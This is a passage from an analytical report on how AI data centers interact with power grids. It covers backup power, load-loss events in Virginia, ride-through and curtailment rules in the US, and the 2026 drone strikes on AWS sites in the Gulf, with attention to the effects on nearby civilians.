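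The group apologized to poorer residents, who it said were not its intended targets. Five days after the attack, it expressed regret about the effect on ordinary people and said it would have chosen a warmer season had it known the consequences. People claiming to be the group's original members published a separate statement rejecting attacks on basic services. Even if the group's stated aim was sincere, the attack seems to have badly hurt people who had no part in AI, without affecting AI itself.

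At nearly 100 hours, the Berlin outage lasted about six times as long as Spain's and longer than any of the fuel supplies in the table. Yet a data center there could probably have kept running more easily than one in Madrid, because the rest of Berlin had electricity, so depots could pump fuel and trucks could bring it into the affected area. German soldiers delivered fuel this way to the emergency generators that kept essential services going. A national outage can prevent such deliveries on the first afternoon, so for a site with backup power, the size of the area without electricity may matter more than the length of the outage.

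### Chips without backup

None of this protects the GPUs at Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, which have neither generators nor a UPS behind them. Microsoft also left out dual-corded distribution, which gives each piece of equipment two separate power feeds. Its reasons were lower cost and faster construction. The campus has some energy storage, but Microsoft describes it only as a way to smooth the rapid power swings that large training jobs cause, not as a way to ride out a power cut.

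Epoch AI estimates that two more buildings have come into operation since Microsoft announced the campus, raising the power of its computing equipment from 321 to 636 MW by June 2026. The site now has the computing capacity of 769,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and OpenAI is likely one of its users. So some of the world's most advanced AI work probably depends second by second on the grid of one American state.

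One company's description of one site is not enough to show how common this design is. Data centers that mainly train AI seem to normally leave out the UPS, as Meier and colleagues reported, but this design leaves out the generators as well. By contrast, Amazon's plans for Project Rainier include 238 emergency generators for a single data center. A company building on a weaker grid than Atlanta's would also have less reason to copy the design.

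A power cut mostly delays a training run. The chips working on a run have to keep exchanging results, so the run stops as soon as a large group of them loses power. When power returns, engineers restart the machines and continue from the last checkpoint, as they do when individual chips fail.

The time lost is roughly

D + T/2 + R

where D is the length of the outage, T is the interval between checkpoints and R is the time needed to restart. The middle term is T/2 because a failure at a random moment falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Suppose the power is off for 12 hours, the run saves a checkpoint every half hour, and restarting takes two hours. The run then loses 14 and a quarter hours, of which only 15 minutes is work that the chips have to repeat. Over a three-month run, this is a delay of less than 1 percent.

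For a very short outage, the restart takes up most of the lost time. Under the same assumptions, a one-second interruption would set computing back about two and a quarter hours, and ten of them would set it back nearly a full day. Restarting could take much longer than two hours if the sudden stop damages equipment or the cooling system needs time to recover.

Microsoft's decision to forgo hundreds of diesel generators looks sensible in peacetime. Epoch AI puts the cost of the campus at $24.1 billion, which over five years comes to about $550,000 an hour, whether or not the equipment is running. If the grid delivers the 99.99 percent availability that Microsoft aims for, the chips stand idle for about 53 minutes a year, which wastes a little under $500,000. Restarts would add to that, but probably not enough to justify buying and maintaining the generators.

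The calculation assumes that outages stay as rare as they are now. In a war, they might come every week and last for days, and a site without generators would lose most of its output. Adding generators at that stage would be slow, because a campus of this size would need many of them when other buyers wanted them too.

Microsoft can also move work to other sites. A dedicated network connects the Atlanta campus to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, and to older supercomputers. If Atlanta lost power, a training run could in principle resume elsewhere from its last checkpoint, if a copy was stored outside Atlanta and enough chips were free. Replacing hundreds of thousands of chips at short notice would mean interrupting or delaying other work. Answering users' questions is easier to move than training, because each request is small and separate.

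### Which would stop first, the homes or the computers?

If a data center's backup power works, nearby homes go dark first and the computers may never stop. In an outage of less than 12 hours, few well-run sites would stop unless a generator failed. After a day or two, fuel tanks would begin to run out, and sites would need deliveries to keep computing. People nearby would have had no light, lifts or electric heating throughout. Their phone service would probably have failed too. During the blackout in Spain, mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four.

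Only a long, widespread outage would stop computing at such a site, and that kind of outage does the most damage to hospitals and water supplies.

When shared grid equipment fails at a site like Fairwater, the chips lose power along with the homes. In a small disturbance, the chips may stop even though the homes keep power. A voltage dip lasting a fraction of a second makes house lights flicker, but it could stop chips without battery backup, and the training run would then need hours to recover.

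Homes might also get their power back sooner. After the North Hyde fire, SSEN reconnected households first because it was short of capacity and the data centers could wait. The chips at Fairwater need more than six times the total demand that the North Hyde outage cut off from the British grid. A utility repairing a damaged network could probably restore every house in the area long before it had 636 MW to spare for a single customer.

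## Does the grid stay up when data centers suddenly drop off it?

The grid has stayed up so far. Large numbers of data centers in Northern Virginia have dropped off it together three times since 2024, and none of the official accounts mentions a household losing power as a result. The largest event, in July 2026, removed about 3,800 MW of demand, some forty times what the North Hyde fire cut off in London. All three events were accidents, and the data centers switched to backup power. But the first seconds after a strike on data centers would be the same for the grid, so these events are probably the best evidence of how a strike would affect power to nearby homes.

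### Why surplus power is hard to get rid of

A sudden loss of demand leaves a surplus of power, which raises the frequency until power plants reduce their output. Grid operators are better prepared for a shortage than for a surplus. *Byte Blackouts*, an analysis by Grid Status, a company that tracks electricity markets, explains that in a shortage operators can call on reserve plants or pay customers to use less, but they have no customers ready to use an extra thousand megawatts on command. Batteries can absorb a surplus by charging, but PJM's region had only about 400 MW of batteries in early 2025, compared with nearly 8,000 MW in Texas and 12,000 MW in California.

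Most of the correction therefore has to come from power plants. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a plant already at its minimum output cannot go lower. More plants are likely to be near their minimum on a mild spring night than on a hot summer day. Two of the three Virginia events happened in July, one in the evening and one in the morning, so they are weak evidence of how the grid would cope when demand is lowest.

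Voltage rises for a different reason. A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power, which sustains voltage. The amount it produces depends mainly on its voltage, while it absorbs I²X, where I is the current and X is the line's reactance (its opposition to changes in current). If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power but produces about the same amount, and the excess raises the voltage.

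Equipment that utilities install to serve large customers can make this worse. Heavy demand lowers voltage, so utilities place capacitor banks near places like Loudoun County to raise it by supplying reactive power. When the data centers disconnect, the capacitors keep raising the voltage until an operator or an automatic device switches them off.

### Three events in Virginia

On July 10, 2024, data centers dropped about 1,500 MW after equipment failed on a 230,000-volt line. NERC's *Incident Review* found that frequency returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage peaked 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. About 1,260 MW of the lost demand stayed off the grid for hours.

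The loss came from about 60 moderate-sized connections at 25 to 30 substations, and each connection lost between 2 and 85 MW, according to *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025). None of these losses would have mattered much alone, but together they equaled the demand of one of the largest AI campuses now planned.

Neither frequency nor voltage reached a level that put the grid at risk, so NERC's measurements don't support Grid Status's claim that the data centers had nearly caused a blackout. Grid Status equated the lost demand to that of nearly a third of Virginia's households. In Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025), Alison Silverstein, a former FERC adviser, warned that data centers behaving this way could cause outages to spread across a region. Her warning looks more reasonable now that a much larger event has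 followed.

*NERC Activities and Plans to Address Reliability Impacts from Large Load Integration* (Lauby, 2025) put the second event, on February 17, 2025, at 1,800 MW, in Loudoun and Fairfax counties. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW. Neither explains the difference, but such figures depend on when the measurement starts and ends and on whether it counts every site that dropped off the grid or only the net fall in demand.

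The third event was more than twice as large as either of the first two. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure caused a fault on another 230,000-volt line. Utility equipment isolated the line as designed, but data centers in the Loudoun and Prince William load pockets switched to backup power, which removed 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. That loss raised the voltage, which led other data centers to disconnect and removed another 1,099 MW.

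Demand fell by 3,779 MW (3.8 percent) across PJM's region and by 3,869 MW (22 percent) in Dominion's zone. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. PJM ordered power plants to cut output and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes, when the rules allow 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM called the event the largest of its kind in its history and said it had not significantly affected the grid's reliability.

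| Date | Demand lost | Peak frequency | Return of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | About 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | Most of it after hours |
| February 17, 2025 | 1,500 or 1,800 MW | Not published in these accounts | Not published in these accounts |
| July 22, 2026 | About 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | Within 30 minutes |

The two waves in 2026 add up to 4,069 MW, which is 200 to 290 MW more than the net fall. Dominion's preliminary findings do not explain the gap. Some data centers in the first wave may have returned to the grid before the second wave left, because certain battery systems reconnect automatically once they detect normal voltage. Other customers were probably also using more power, since it was a weekday morning in July, when demand normally climbs, and many ordinary appliances draw slightly more when the voltage is high.

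### Why so many sites left together

In all three events, the data centers' equipment worked from the owners' point of view, because it protected the computers. Savalia argues that thousands of similar devices react to a disturbance in the same way at nearly the same time because companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, and that no single setting was wrong.

A standard utility practice can also cause data centers with these designs to disconnect. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a lightning strike or a branch that falls clear, so automatic switches reconnect a line shortly after a fault. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another short dip in voltage across the area. Some data centers treat repeated dips as a sign of an unreliable supply and move to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. NERC attributed most of the loss in 2024 to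 this interaction. It should be possible to fix, because neither utilities nor data centers rely on the other's equipment working as it does now.

### How far does the frequency rise?

Engineers often estimate the effect of a sudden loss on frequency with the formula

Δf ≈ ΔP / β

where Δf is the change in frequency in hertz, ΔP is the lost demand in megawatts, and β is the grid's frequency response, the number of megawatts it takes to move the frequency by one hertz. A higher β means a steadier grid.

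The two July events give rough values of β for the Eastern Interconnection, which includes Virginia, if we assume that the frequency was exactly 60 Hz before each one. In 2024, losing 1,500 MW of load raised the frequency by 0.047 Hz, so β was about 32,000 MW per hertz. In 2026, losing 3,800 MW raised it by 0.092 Hz, so β was about 41,000 MW per hertz.

These estimates are rough, partly because grid frequency always varies slightly. If it had started at 59.98 Hz in the 2024 event, the estimate would fall to about 22,000, and if it had started at 60.02 Hz, the estimate would rise to about 56,000. The formula also normally uses the frequency at which the grid settles before operators intervene, rather than the peak.

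The 2026 estimate also depends on timing. Wharton, for PJM, recorded the whole fall in demand within about a minute, but Dominion logged the second wave nearly a minute later than that. If the peak came before the second wave, a 2,970 MW drop in demand caused it, and β was about 32,000, almost the same as in 2024, though the match may be a coincidence.

With either value, frequency does not appear to be an immediate danger on this grid. PJM (2026) says that it already serves around 10 GW of large computational loads, which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines. If all of them disconnected at once, the formula gives a rise of 0.24 to 0.31 Hz. That would be a serious disturbance, several times worse than any of the three events, but the grid would probably survive it. PJM expects up to 30 GW more by 2030, and a sudden loss of 40 GW would be far too large for a simple proportional formula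 to be reliable.

Connections to neighboring grids helped Virginia. In the half minute around the first wave in 2026, the flow of power out of PJM to adjoining regions rose by nearly 3,200 MW, from about 2,100 to 5,300, as power plants from Florida to Canada reduced their output.

Ireland has no such help from neighbors, except what operators can program its direct-current cables to provide. To limit the frequency change from a 1,500 MW loss to the 0.047 Hz seen in 2024, the island would need a frequency response of 32,000 MW per hertz, a figure more than four times its peak demand in megawatts.

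Scaling by grid size gives a rough estimate of Ireland's actual β. If demand on the whole Eastern Interconnection was 450 GW on the morning of the 2026 event, including 100 GW in PJM, the island's peak of 7.5 GW is one-sixtieth of the total, and scaling β by the same ratio would give about 600 MW per hertz. This is probably too low, because a small grid needs more reserve relative to its size, so a range of 600 to 1,800 MW per hertz seems safer.

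Data centers in the Republic of Ireland use about 875 MW on average. Losing all of that demand at once would raise the grid's frequency by 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. That is five to sixteen times the rise in Virginia in 2026, even though the lost demand would be less than a quarter as large. Within that range, generators would begin disconnecting to avoid damage, which could turn the surplus of power into a shortage. Losing a single 100 MW site would raise the frequency by only 0.06 to 0.17 Hz. The danger in Ireland is therefore that many sites disconnect together. This is more likely because data centers are concentrated around Dublin, so one fault could lower the voltage at most of them.

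### Why voltage may become a problem first

When data centers suddenly disconnect, frequency rises across the entire grid, while voltage rises mostly near the data centers. In 2024, frequency rose by less than 0.1 percent, while local voltage reached 7 percent above nominal. Both were tolerable, but voltage came much closer to its limit. Bauer notes that it stayed within 10 percent of nominal.

The 2026 event is stronger evidence, because high voltage caused the second wave. An outage could keep growing this way, since lost demand raises the voltage and high voltage causes more demand to disconnect. In Virginia the process stopped after one repetition. Automatic devices and operators switched off capacitor banks. Operators also connected two reactors, which absorb reactive power, and nearby generators absorbed some too. All this took about four minutes from the first fault.

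The blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that rising voltage can bring down a whole national grid, although data centers did not cause it and the Iberian grid differed from Virginia's in many ways. Households near a data center cluster are probably more at risk from a local overvoltage that disconnects generators or lines than from a continent-wide rise in frequency.

The number of megawatts lost is a poor measure of this danger. Losing 1,000 MW in one load pocket, where long, lightly loaded lines and many capacitors remain connected, could be harder to handle than losing 3,000 MW spread over several states. Estimating the danger requires a detailed model of the local grid and of how each data center responds. NERC's first recommendation after the 2024 event was that utilities require such models from large customers. Many utilities evidently did not have them, since the operators had not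 expected the loss.

### How much can Texas and Ireland afford to lose?

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT. It is much larger than Ireland's and much smaller than the Eastern Interconnection. In 2025 studies, ERCOT estimated that this grid could safely absorb a sudden loss of at most about 2,600 MW of demand, which would raise the frequency to 60.4 Hz. That implies a β of 6,500 MW per hertz, about a fifth of the 2024 estimate for the eastern grid. The 2026 loss in Virginia was almost 50% larger than the Texas limit.

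| Grid | Sudden loss | β, MW per hertz | Rise in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Interconnection, July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 32,000 | 0.047 Hz, measured |
| Eastern Interconnection, July 2026 | 3,800 MW | 41,000 | 0.092 Hz, measured |
| Eastern Interconnection, all of PJM's large computational loads | 10,000 MW | 32,000 to 41,000 | 0.24 to 0.31 Hz |
| Texas, at its planning limit | 2,600 MW | 6,500 | 0.4 Hz |
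| Ireland, all data centers at average use | 875 MW | 600 to 1,800 (a guess) | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz |

No loss on the scale of the Virginia events appears in the published records for Texas's computing customers. Lauby counted 25 losses of 100 to 400 MW each at cryptocurrency mines between November 2023 and January 2025. But the load that could disconnect is growing quickly. *ERCOT Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements (Proposed)* (Gravois, 2026) lists 5,728 MW of large loads that had gone through ERCOT's connection process and were operating in February 2026, and about 17,000 MW more that had been approved to start or had completed their planning studies. Not all of these loads are data centers, but the operating sites alone total more than twice the limit, and two AI campuses of 1.5 GW each would exceed it if one fault disconnected both.

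The closest benchmark for how much demand Ireland's grid can safely lose at once is probably the size of its export cables to Britain, which carry around 500 MW each. A cable that fails while exporting removes demand from the island's grid, just as a data center does when it disconnects, so EirGrid must already be ready for a sudden loss of about that size. Irish data centers together use 1.75 times as much, so a fault that disconnected more than about three-fifths of that load would exceed the loss of one fully loaded cable.

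Planning limits like these are deliberately cautious. Beyond them, the power may still stay on, but the operator can no longer guarantee it. The outcome depends on the hour, the season and which power plants are running.

### What would be different if someone destroyed the data centers?

Destroyed data centers would stay offline, unlike those in Virginia that came back after half an hour in July 2026. This probably matters less to homes than it seems. In 2024, most of the lost demand stayed off the grid for hours, but the frequency settled in about four minutes. Once power plants have reduced their output, a grid can run at lower demand indefinitely. It has more spare capacity, and a load pocket that was short of transmission is less constrained.

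Permanent loss of data centers even removes one risk, the sudden return of their demand. When data centers switch back from backup power, thousands of megawatts of demand can reappear with little warning, and operators need enough generation ready to meet it. NERC considers the pace of reconnection as important as the pace at which power plants start up. In 2024 and 2026, the return caused no significant trouble. If a strike destroyed some sites and left others on backup power, operators would still be uncertain how much demand could return.

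A strike on one data center might remove much more demand from the grid than that data center was using. In July 2026, a fault on one power line caused 3,800 MW of data-center demand to drop off the grid, although nothing had happened to the data centers themselves. An explosion that short-circuited a site's own substation could cause a similar voltage dip, and neighboring sites could respond by switching to backup power. Their computers would keep running, so the attacker would gain nothing from this extra loss of demand, but the grid serving nearby homes would have to absorb all of it.

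Physical damage could also disable the equipment a utility needs to recover. In 2026 Dominion lost only one line and still had the rest of its equipment, including the capacitor banks and reactors it needed to correct the voltage. Clustered data center substations stand close to lines and equipment that serve other customers, and debris, fire or a strike that misses its target could damage several of these at once. The margins that planners keep under the N-1 rule do not generally cover several such losses in one neighborhood while a fifth of local demand also drops off.

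The three events suggest that homes would very likely keep their power after a strike on one building in Virginia that damaged nothing outside the site's fence. The evidence is much weaker for simultaneous strikes on several sites, damage to shared lines, and small grids. An isolated campus in Texas is an intermediate case because it has few neighbors that might disconnect along with it, but one such campus could account for more than half of the loss of demand that ERCOT considers safe.

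### Rules to keep data centers connected

US regulators responded to these events by drafting ride-through rules for data centers. At the time of the July 2026 event, NERC's mandatory reliability standards covered utilities, grid operators and power plants, but not data centers.

On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards for computational loads by December 31 and a plan for the second set by March 1, 2027. NERC had offered to meet almost the same deadlines voluntarily, but FERC wanted more certainty.

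The first set of national rules will not require data centers to stay connected. The drafts NERC (2026) released for comment in August covered how large sites connect, what data they must give utilities, and how they communicate with grid operators, coordinate their protective equipment and record disturbances. NERC expects minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027. This order makes some sense, because operators cannot judge which requirements a local grid needs until they know how the sites behave. But it also means the national rules will not address the cause of the Virginia events for some time.

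Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards then passed their final industry ballot in October but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

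As written in October, the standards would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more. That covers the big AI campuses but may exclude some of the connections that dropped load in 2024, which lost about 25 MW each on average and never more than 85 MW. Some of those connections presumably belonged to larger sites that would qualify as a whole. If many did not, a fault could still disconnect hundreds of megawatts that the standards don't cover.

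PJM has been preparing its own rules rather than waiting for the national requirements, and its statements about the July event grew more alarmed as it did so. In August it reported no significant reliability impacts. In September, PJM (2026) quoted its operations director, David Souder, calling this way of running the grid "unsustainable", and in November it said that such transfers had "posed serious threats" to reliability and safety. These descriptions are compatible, since a dangerous event can end well, but PJM was by then arguing for a proposal.

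PJM's proposal, filed on November 16, would require new sites of 50 MW or more to show before they connect that they can ride through disturbances. Existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM asked for the rules to take effect on January 16, 2027, and says they would have reduced the impact of the July event if data centers had been following them. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) schedules further work for 2027, including limits on how fast large sites may change their demand.

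Texas acted first when its utility commission approved ride-through rules in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). The rules took effect on August 1, but the voltage rules exempt many older sites, including those operating or approved to start by November 14, 2025, and many that had signed connection agreements before then. Some of the requirements are not fully enforceable until 2028. A large part of the computing load now running in Texas may therefore keep disconnecting as before.

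Existing sites are harder to bring into compliance than new ones everywhere. Savalia writes that some can comply by adjusting their equipment, others need new software from manufacturers or design changes that take years, and some cannot comply with the equipment they have, so PJM's one-year deadline looks demanding. There is a precedent, though, in wind and solar plants, many of which used to disconnect during minor disturbances for much the same reason. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, but Savalia notes that these were not enough and that mandatory standards eventually followed.

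In a conflict, ride-through rules could keep other data centers nearby connected when one is destroyed, so that a strike on a 200 MW site removed closer to 200 MW of demand than several thousand. Utilities and data center companies are making these changes to cope with lightning and loose cables, but the changes would also make nearby homes more likely to keep their power after an attack.

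## Can a grid operator cut off data centers and leave homes on?

Grid operators sometimes cut off customers deliberately when electricity runs short, so separability can be tested without an attack. The July 2026 event in Virginia suggests that the wiring often lets data centers leave the grid while homes keep their power, but in that case the data centers' own equipment disconnected them. To do the same, an operator needs a switch that isolates the site and the legal authority to use it. In much of the United States, the legal authority seems to be harder to get.

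### Choosing whom to cut

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* summarizes the rules for the three levels of Energy Emergency Alert that American grid operators can declare as supply tightens. Before asking for level 3, an operator must bring every available power plant online and call on customers who have agreed to use less in an emergency (demand response). At level 3, the operator may have to interrupt firm load, meaning customers who have made no such agreement, which includes most homes.

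The grid operator tells each utility how many megawatts of demand to cut, and the utility opens switches at its substations. Each switch typically controls a feeder, a distribution line that may supply hundreds or thousands of customers, so the operator doesn't pick individual homes. Utilities try to spare feeders that serve hospitals and rotate the cuts among the others. In a very large shortage, too few feeders remain for rotation to work, as happened in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. A federal inquiry counted more than 200 deaths.

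A large data center with its own substation has its own switch, so the utility can disconnect it without cutting off anyone else. By JLARC's rule of thumb, disconnecting one 500 MW campus would save as much power as blacking out fifty Virginia towns of 10,000 people each.

A smaller data center may share a feeder with houses and shops, so the utility can't cut it off without cutting them off too. If the feeder also serves a hospital, the data center will probably keep its power when the utility cuts off other feeders. The utility could ask the company to switch to its generators, or install a remote-controlled switch at the site, but it would have to arrange either in advance. This is mainly a problem with older and smaller sites, and operators should be able to cut off almost any large AI campus without cutting off homes.

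Automatic load shedding happens too fast for a grid operator to choose between data centers and homes. Engineers decide well in advance which blocks of customers to cut and in what order, so a data center loses power early only if they put it in one of the first blocks.

### What Texas law requires

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* made selective disconnection a legal requirement in 2025. The requirement covers customers that take power at transmission voltage and connect after December 31, 2025. Before such a customer connects, the utility must have a protocol for curtailing the site during firm load shed, along with any equipment the protocol needs. The law does not specify the equipment. Many of the bill's other provisions apply to sites of about 75 MW and up, but this one has no minimum size. It exempts certain critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities.

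| Power | Sites it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Transmission-voltage customers that connected after 2025, of any size | During firm load shed |
| Backup or curtail | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can carry at least half of their demand | Around an energy emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all its market services |
| Paid reductions | Sites of at least 75 MW that volunteer | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |
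| Conditions on shared sites | New sites above 75 MW that share a location with an existing power plant | As the state sets case by case |

The cut-off power ensures that utilities can disconnect data centers during the same emergency as homes, but it does not require them to disconnect data centers first. Under the backup-or-curtail power, ERCOT can have the utility require a site either to run its backup generators or to reduce its demand. This comes closer to a priority because ERCOT can use it before any home loses electricity.

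This earlier step appears not to cover the sites whose computing would be easiest to stop. The law defines backup as generation that cannot export power to the grid and can serve at least half of the site's demand. If a campus without generators, like Microsoft's near Atlanta, were in Texas, the step would not cover it, and the utility could cut it off only once firm load shedding began. The step would also not cover a site whose own plant can export power.

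Most of the computing load now running in Texas probably also falls outside the cut-off requirement, because most of the large loads that ERCOT listed as operating in February 2026 must have connected before 2026. Utilities may well be able to disconnect many of these sites anyway, since a site with its own substation has a switch even if the law doesn't require one.

The Texas utility commission is turning the law into detailed rules through five projects, according to Mondaq, and some of these were in place by late 2026. The commission has adopted the rule on shared sites, according to a notice from the Texas Secretary of State. The interconnection standards, which are supposed to include the backup-or-curtail requirement, reached the draft stage on March 12, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), and Mondaq's timetable had the final version due by the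 middle of the year. In June the commission also approved a new process for evaluating connection requests, according to San Saba News' *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026), but that process doesn't cover who gets disconnected in an emergency.

The commission has already used its power over shared sites. Utility Dive reports that it approved a data center beside a wind farm on condition that the data center curtail in emergencies. It also concluded that a second load there could not stay online while the first one curtailed, because curtailment is meant to free generation for the grid. So a data center that shares a site with an existing power plant may have to give up some of that plant's output when electricity is scarce.

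### Who goes first on other grids?

PJM tried to go further than Texas and have some new data centers disconnected before existing customers, but it faced a legal obstacle. In a January letter quoted in a presentation by PJM (2026), PJM's board acknowledged that the operator has no authority to direct individual retail customers to curtail their power use. Local utilities have to do that, largely under state rules.

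In August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve a plan described in Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. New loads of 50 MW or more could connect from June 2027 without first securing enough new generating capacity to cover their demand. In return, PJM could have the uncovered part of that demand reduced in a shortage before it called on customers in its existing demand-response programs. PJM's Christopher Pilong described this as a new step "prior to impacting existing customers". A data center's place in the order of cuts would depend on whether it had brought new capacity to the grid, not on its type of computing.

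FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 on the grounds that the curtailment scheme intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision leaves the issue largely to the states (SEJ, 2026, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*). The discrimination objection has some merit in market terms, because two similar data centers could get different service depending on when they connected. It seems much weaker when safety is considered, because a data center with generators loses little when it leaves the grid for an evening, while a family without heat in a winter storm may be in danger.

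FERC has claimed more authority where a data center shares a site with a power plant. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains that FERC rejected arguments that only states could regulate these arrangements, because FERC oversees how power plants connect to the interstate grid. Shared sites that accept an interim, non-firm service from PJM agree to curtail ahead of emergencies. The legal basis for disconnecting a data center may therefore be clearer when it shares a site with a power plant.

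PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. The proposals cover flexible demand and requirements to bring new capacity, among other things (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). As of that filing, PJM had no standing rule for cutting off data centers before homes.

Ireland and Great Britain set their own order of disconnection, so these American decisions do not bind them. SSEN put households ahead of data centers after the North Hyde fire, but it did so by asking companies whose generators were already running. The case is therefore weak evidence of who would be disconnected first in a national shortage. The choice would matter a great deal in Ireland, where moving all the data centers to backup power would cover a shortfall of more than a tenth of the island's peak demand.

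### Using the data centers' generators

In early 2026 the US government temporarily worked around PJM's lack of authority. On January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators to be ready to use backup generation at data centers and other large sites (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern*, 2026). He relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary order electricity to be generated and delivered during an emergency.

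ERCOT applied for an emergency order two days later. Its *Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act* (2026) forecast demand of about 84,000 MW for the following Monday, above ERCOT's winter record of 80,560 MW. Wright signed an order the same evening, and an amended version followed on January 25. The amended order let generators exceed the limits in their federal environmental permits, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Senate Bill 6's backup-or-curtail power leaves all emissions limits in force, which could restrict how long diesel generators may run.

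PJM received a similar order on January 26, which the department later extended to February 2, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. PJM calls on demand-response customers and appeals to the public to use less.
2. It tells the companies that own the transmission lines how much relief it needs, and they and the local utilities contact data centers to switch to backup power.
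3. If that is not enough, PJM orders utilities to cut off firm load, which includes homes.

While such an order is in force, data centers with backup power are cut off before homes. But the steps can overlap if conditions worsen quickly, and the second step depends on utilities reaching their customers in time. PJM said on January 29 that it expected to get through the storm without using the procedure.

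The orders have since become almost routine. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) covered three hot days in May, when PJM expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the peak. The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) reports another, signed on June 30, for an early-July heat wave. The American Public Power Association reports one in late July for the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States. The association also reports that backup generators ran in Florida in February under emergency orders, though it is not clear whether any were at data centers.

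The orders described in BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026) have data centers give up grid power and burn their own fuel so that utilities have more electricity for everyone else. This is nearly the opposite of the article's headline, which says that data centers "get priority".

Backup generators can help without sending any power to the grid. Suppose a region has 95,000 MW of supply and 100,000 MW of demand, including 10,000 MW from data centers. If half of the data-center load moves to backup generators, demand on the grid falls to 95,000 MW and no one has to lose power. The Department of Energy estimates that more than 35 GW of unused backup generation is available nationwide, at data centers and other sites. That is more than the record peak in Dominion's zone, but the actual drop in demand would be smaller because some generators would fail to start and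 others serve buildings that were already using little power.

Backup generators can be even more useful in a load pocket, because a data center there frees capacity on the lines into the area as soon as it switches to backup. PJM has a separate version of its procedure for these local shortages. Utilities can move sites to backup in stages to avoid the sudden surplus of power that followed the faults in Virginia. PJM also requires sites to coordinate their return to the grid.

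The January order for Texas and the May order for PJM exempt backup generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals, water plants and defense facilities. This exemption could matter in a war, because a data center doing military AI work might qualify as a defense facility. If so, it could keep drawing grid power while commercial data centers switched to diesel, and perhaps even while homes lost power.

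### Who could order the computing to stop?

Disconnecting a data center takes its demand off the grid, but the computing continues if the site has working backup or its own power plant. The emergency orders rely on this by requiring sites to run their generators, and the Texas law lets a site with enough backup comply without switching off any chips. Disconnection would stop the chips at once only at a site like Fairwater, where they have no other power source.

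A grid operator has little power over what happens on the customer's side of the meter. Section 202(c) is broader, but it concerns the supply of electricity and requires an emergency such as a shortage. A government would have difficulty using it to halt a dangerous training run while power was plentiful. The government would more likely need a court order, wartime powers or a law that regulates AI companies directly.

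With that authority, the government could order the company to end the run, and staff could do so within minutes while the cooling and lights stayed on. It would need to cut the site's power mainly if the company refused. The utility could then open the switch at the site's substation, and officials could block fuel deliveries. Together, these steps would stop most diesel-backed sites within a day or two. A site with its own gas plant could keep going as long as its pipeline supplied gas, so officials would also have to shut off the gas or send people inside.

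Only the government that controls the territory can use these options, so they are not available to a rival state threatening sabotage under MAIM. If the threatened government itself decided to halt a training run, it could do so without cutting power to any homes.

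## What did the 2026 drone strikes on Gulf data centers do to civilians?

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Homes nearby seem to have kept their electricity, but people in the region lost access to banking, payments and other services that ran on the damaged computers. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before and had killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Iran was striking back at Gulf states that host American bases. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the attack as apparently the first deliberate air strike on data centers in any conflict.

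### What the drones damaged

Most of what outsiders know comes from short notices on Amazon's status page, which Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces. Amazon first reported a "localized power issue" in Bahrain and "objects" that had hit a site in the UAE. It took nearly 36 hours to mention drones, according to The Stack. It then reported direct hits on two facilities in the UAE and a strike close to one in Bahrain. It said the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted power to its equipment, and that in some places water from firefighting had caused further damage.

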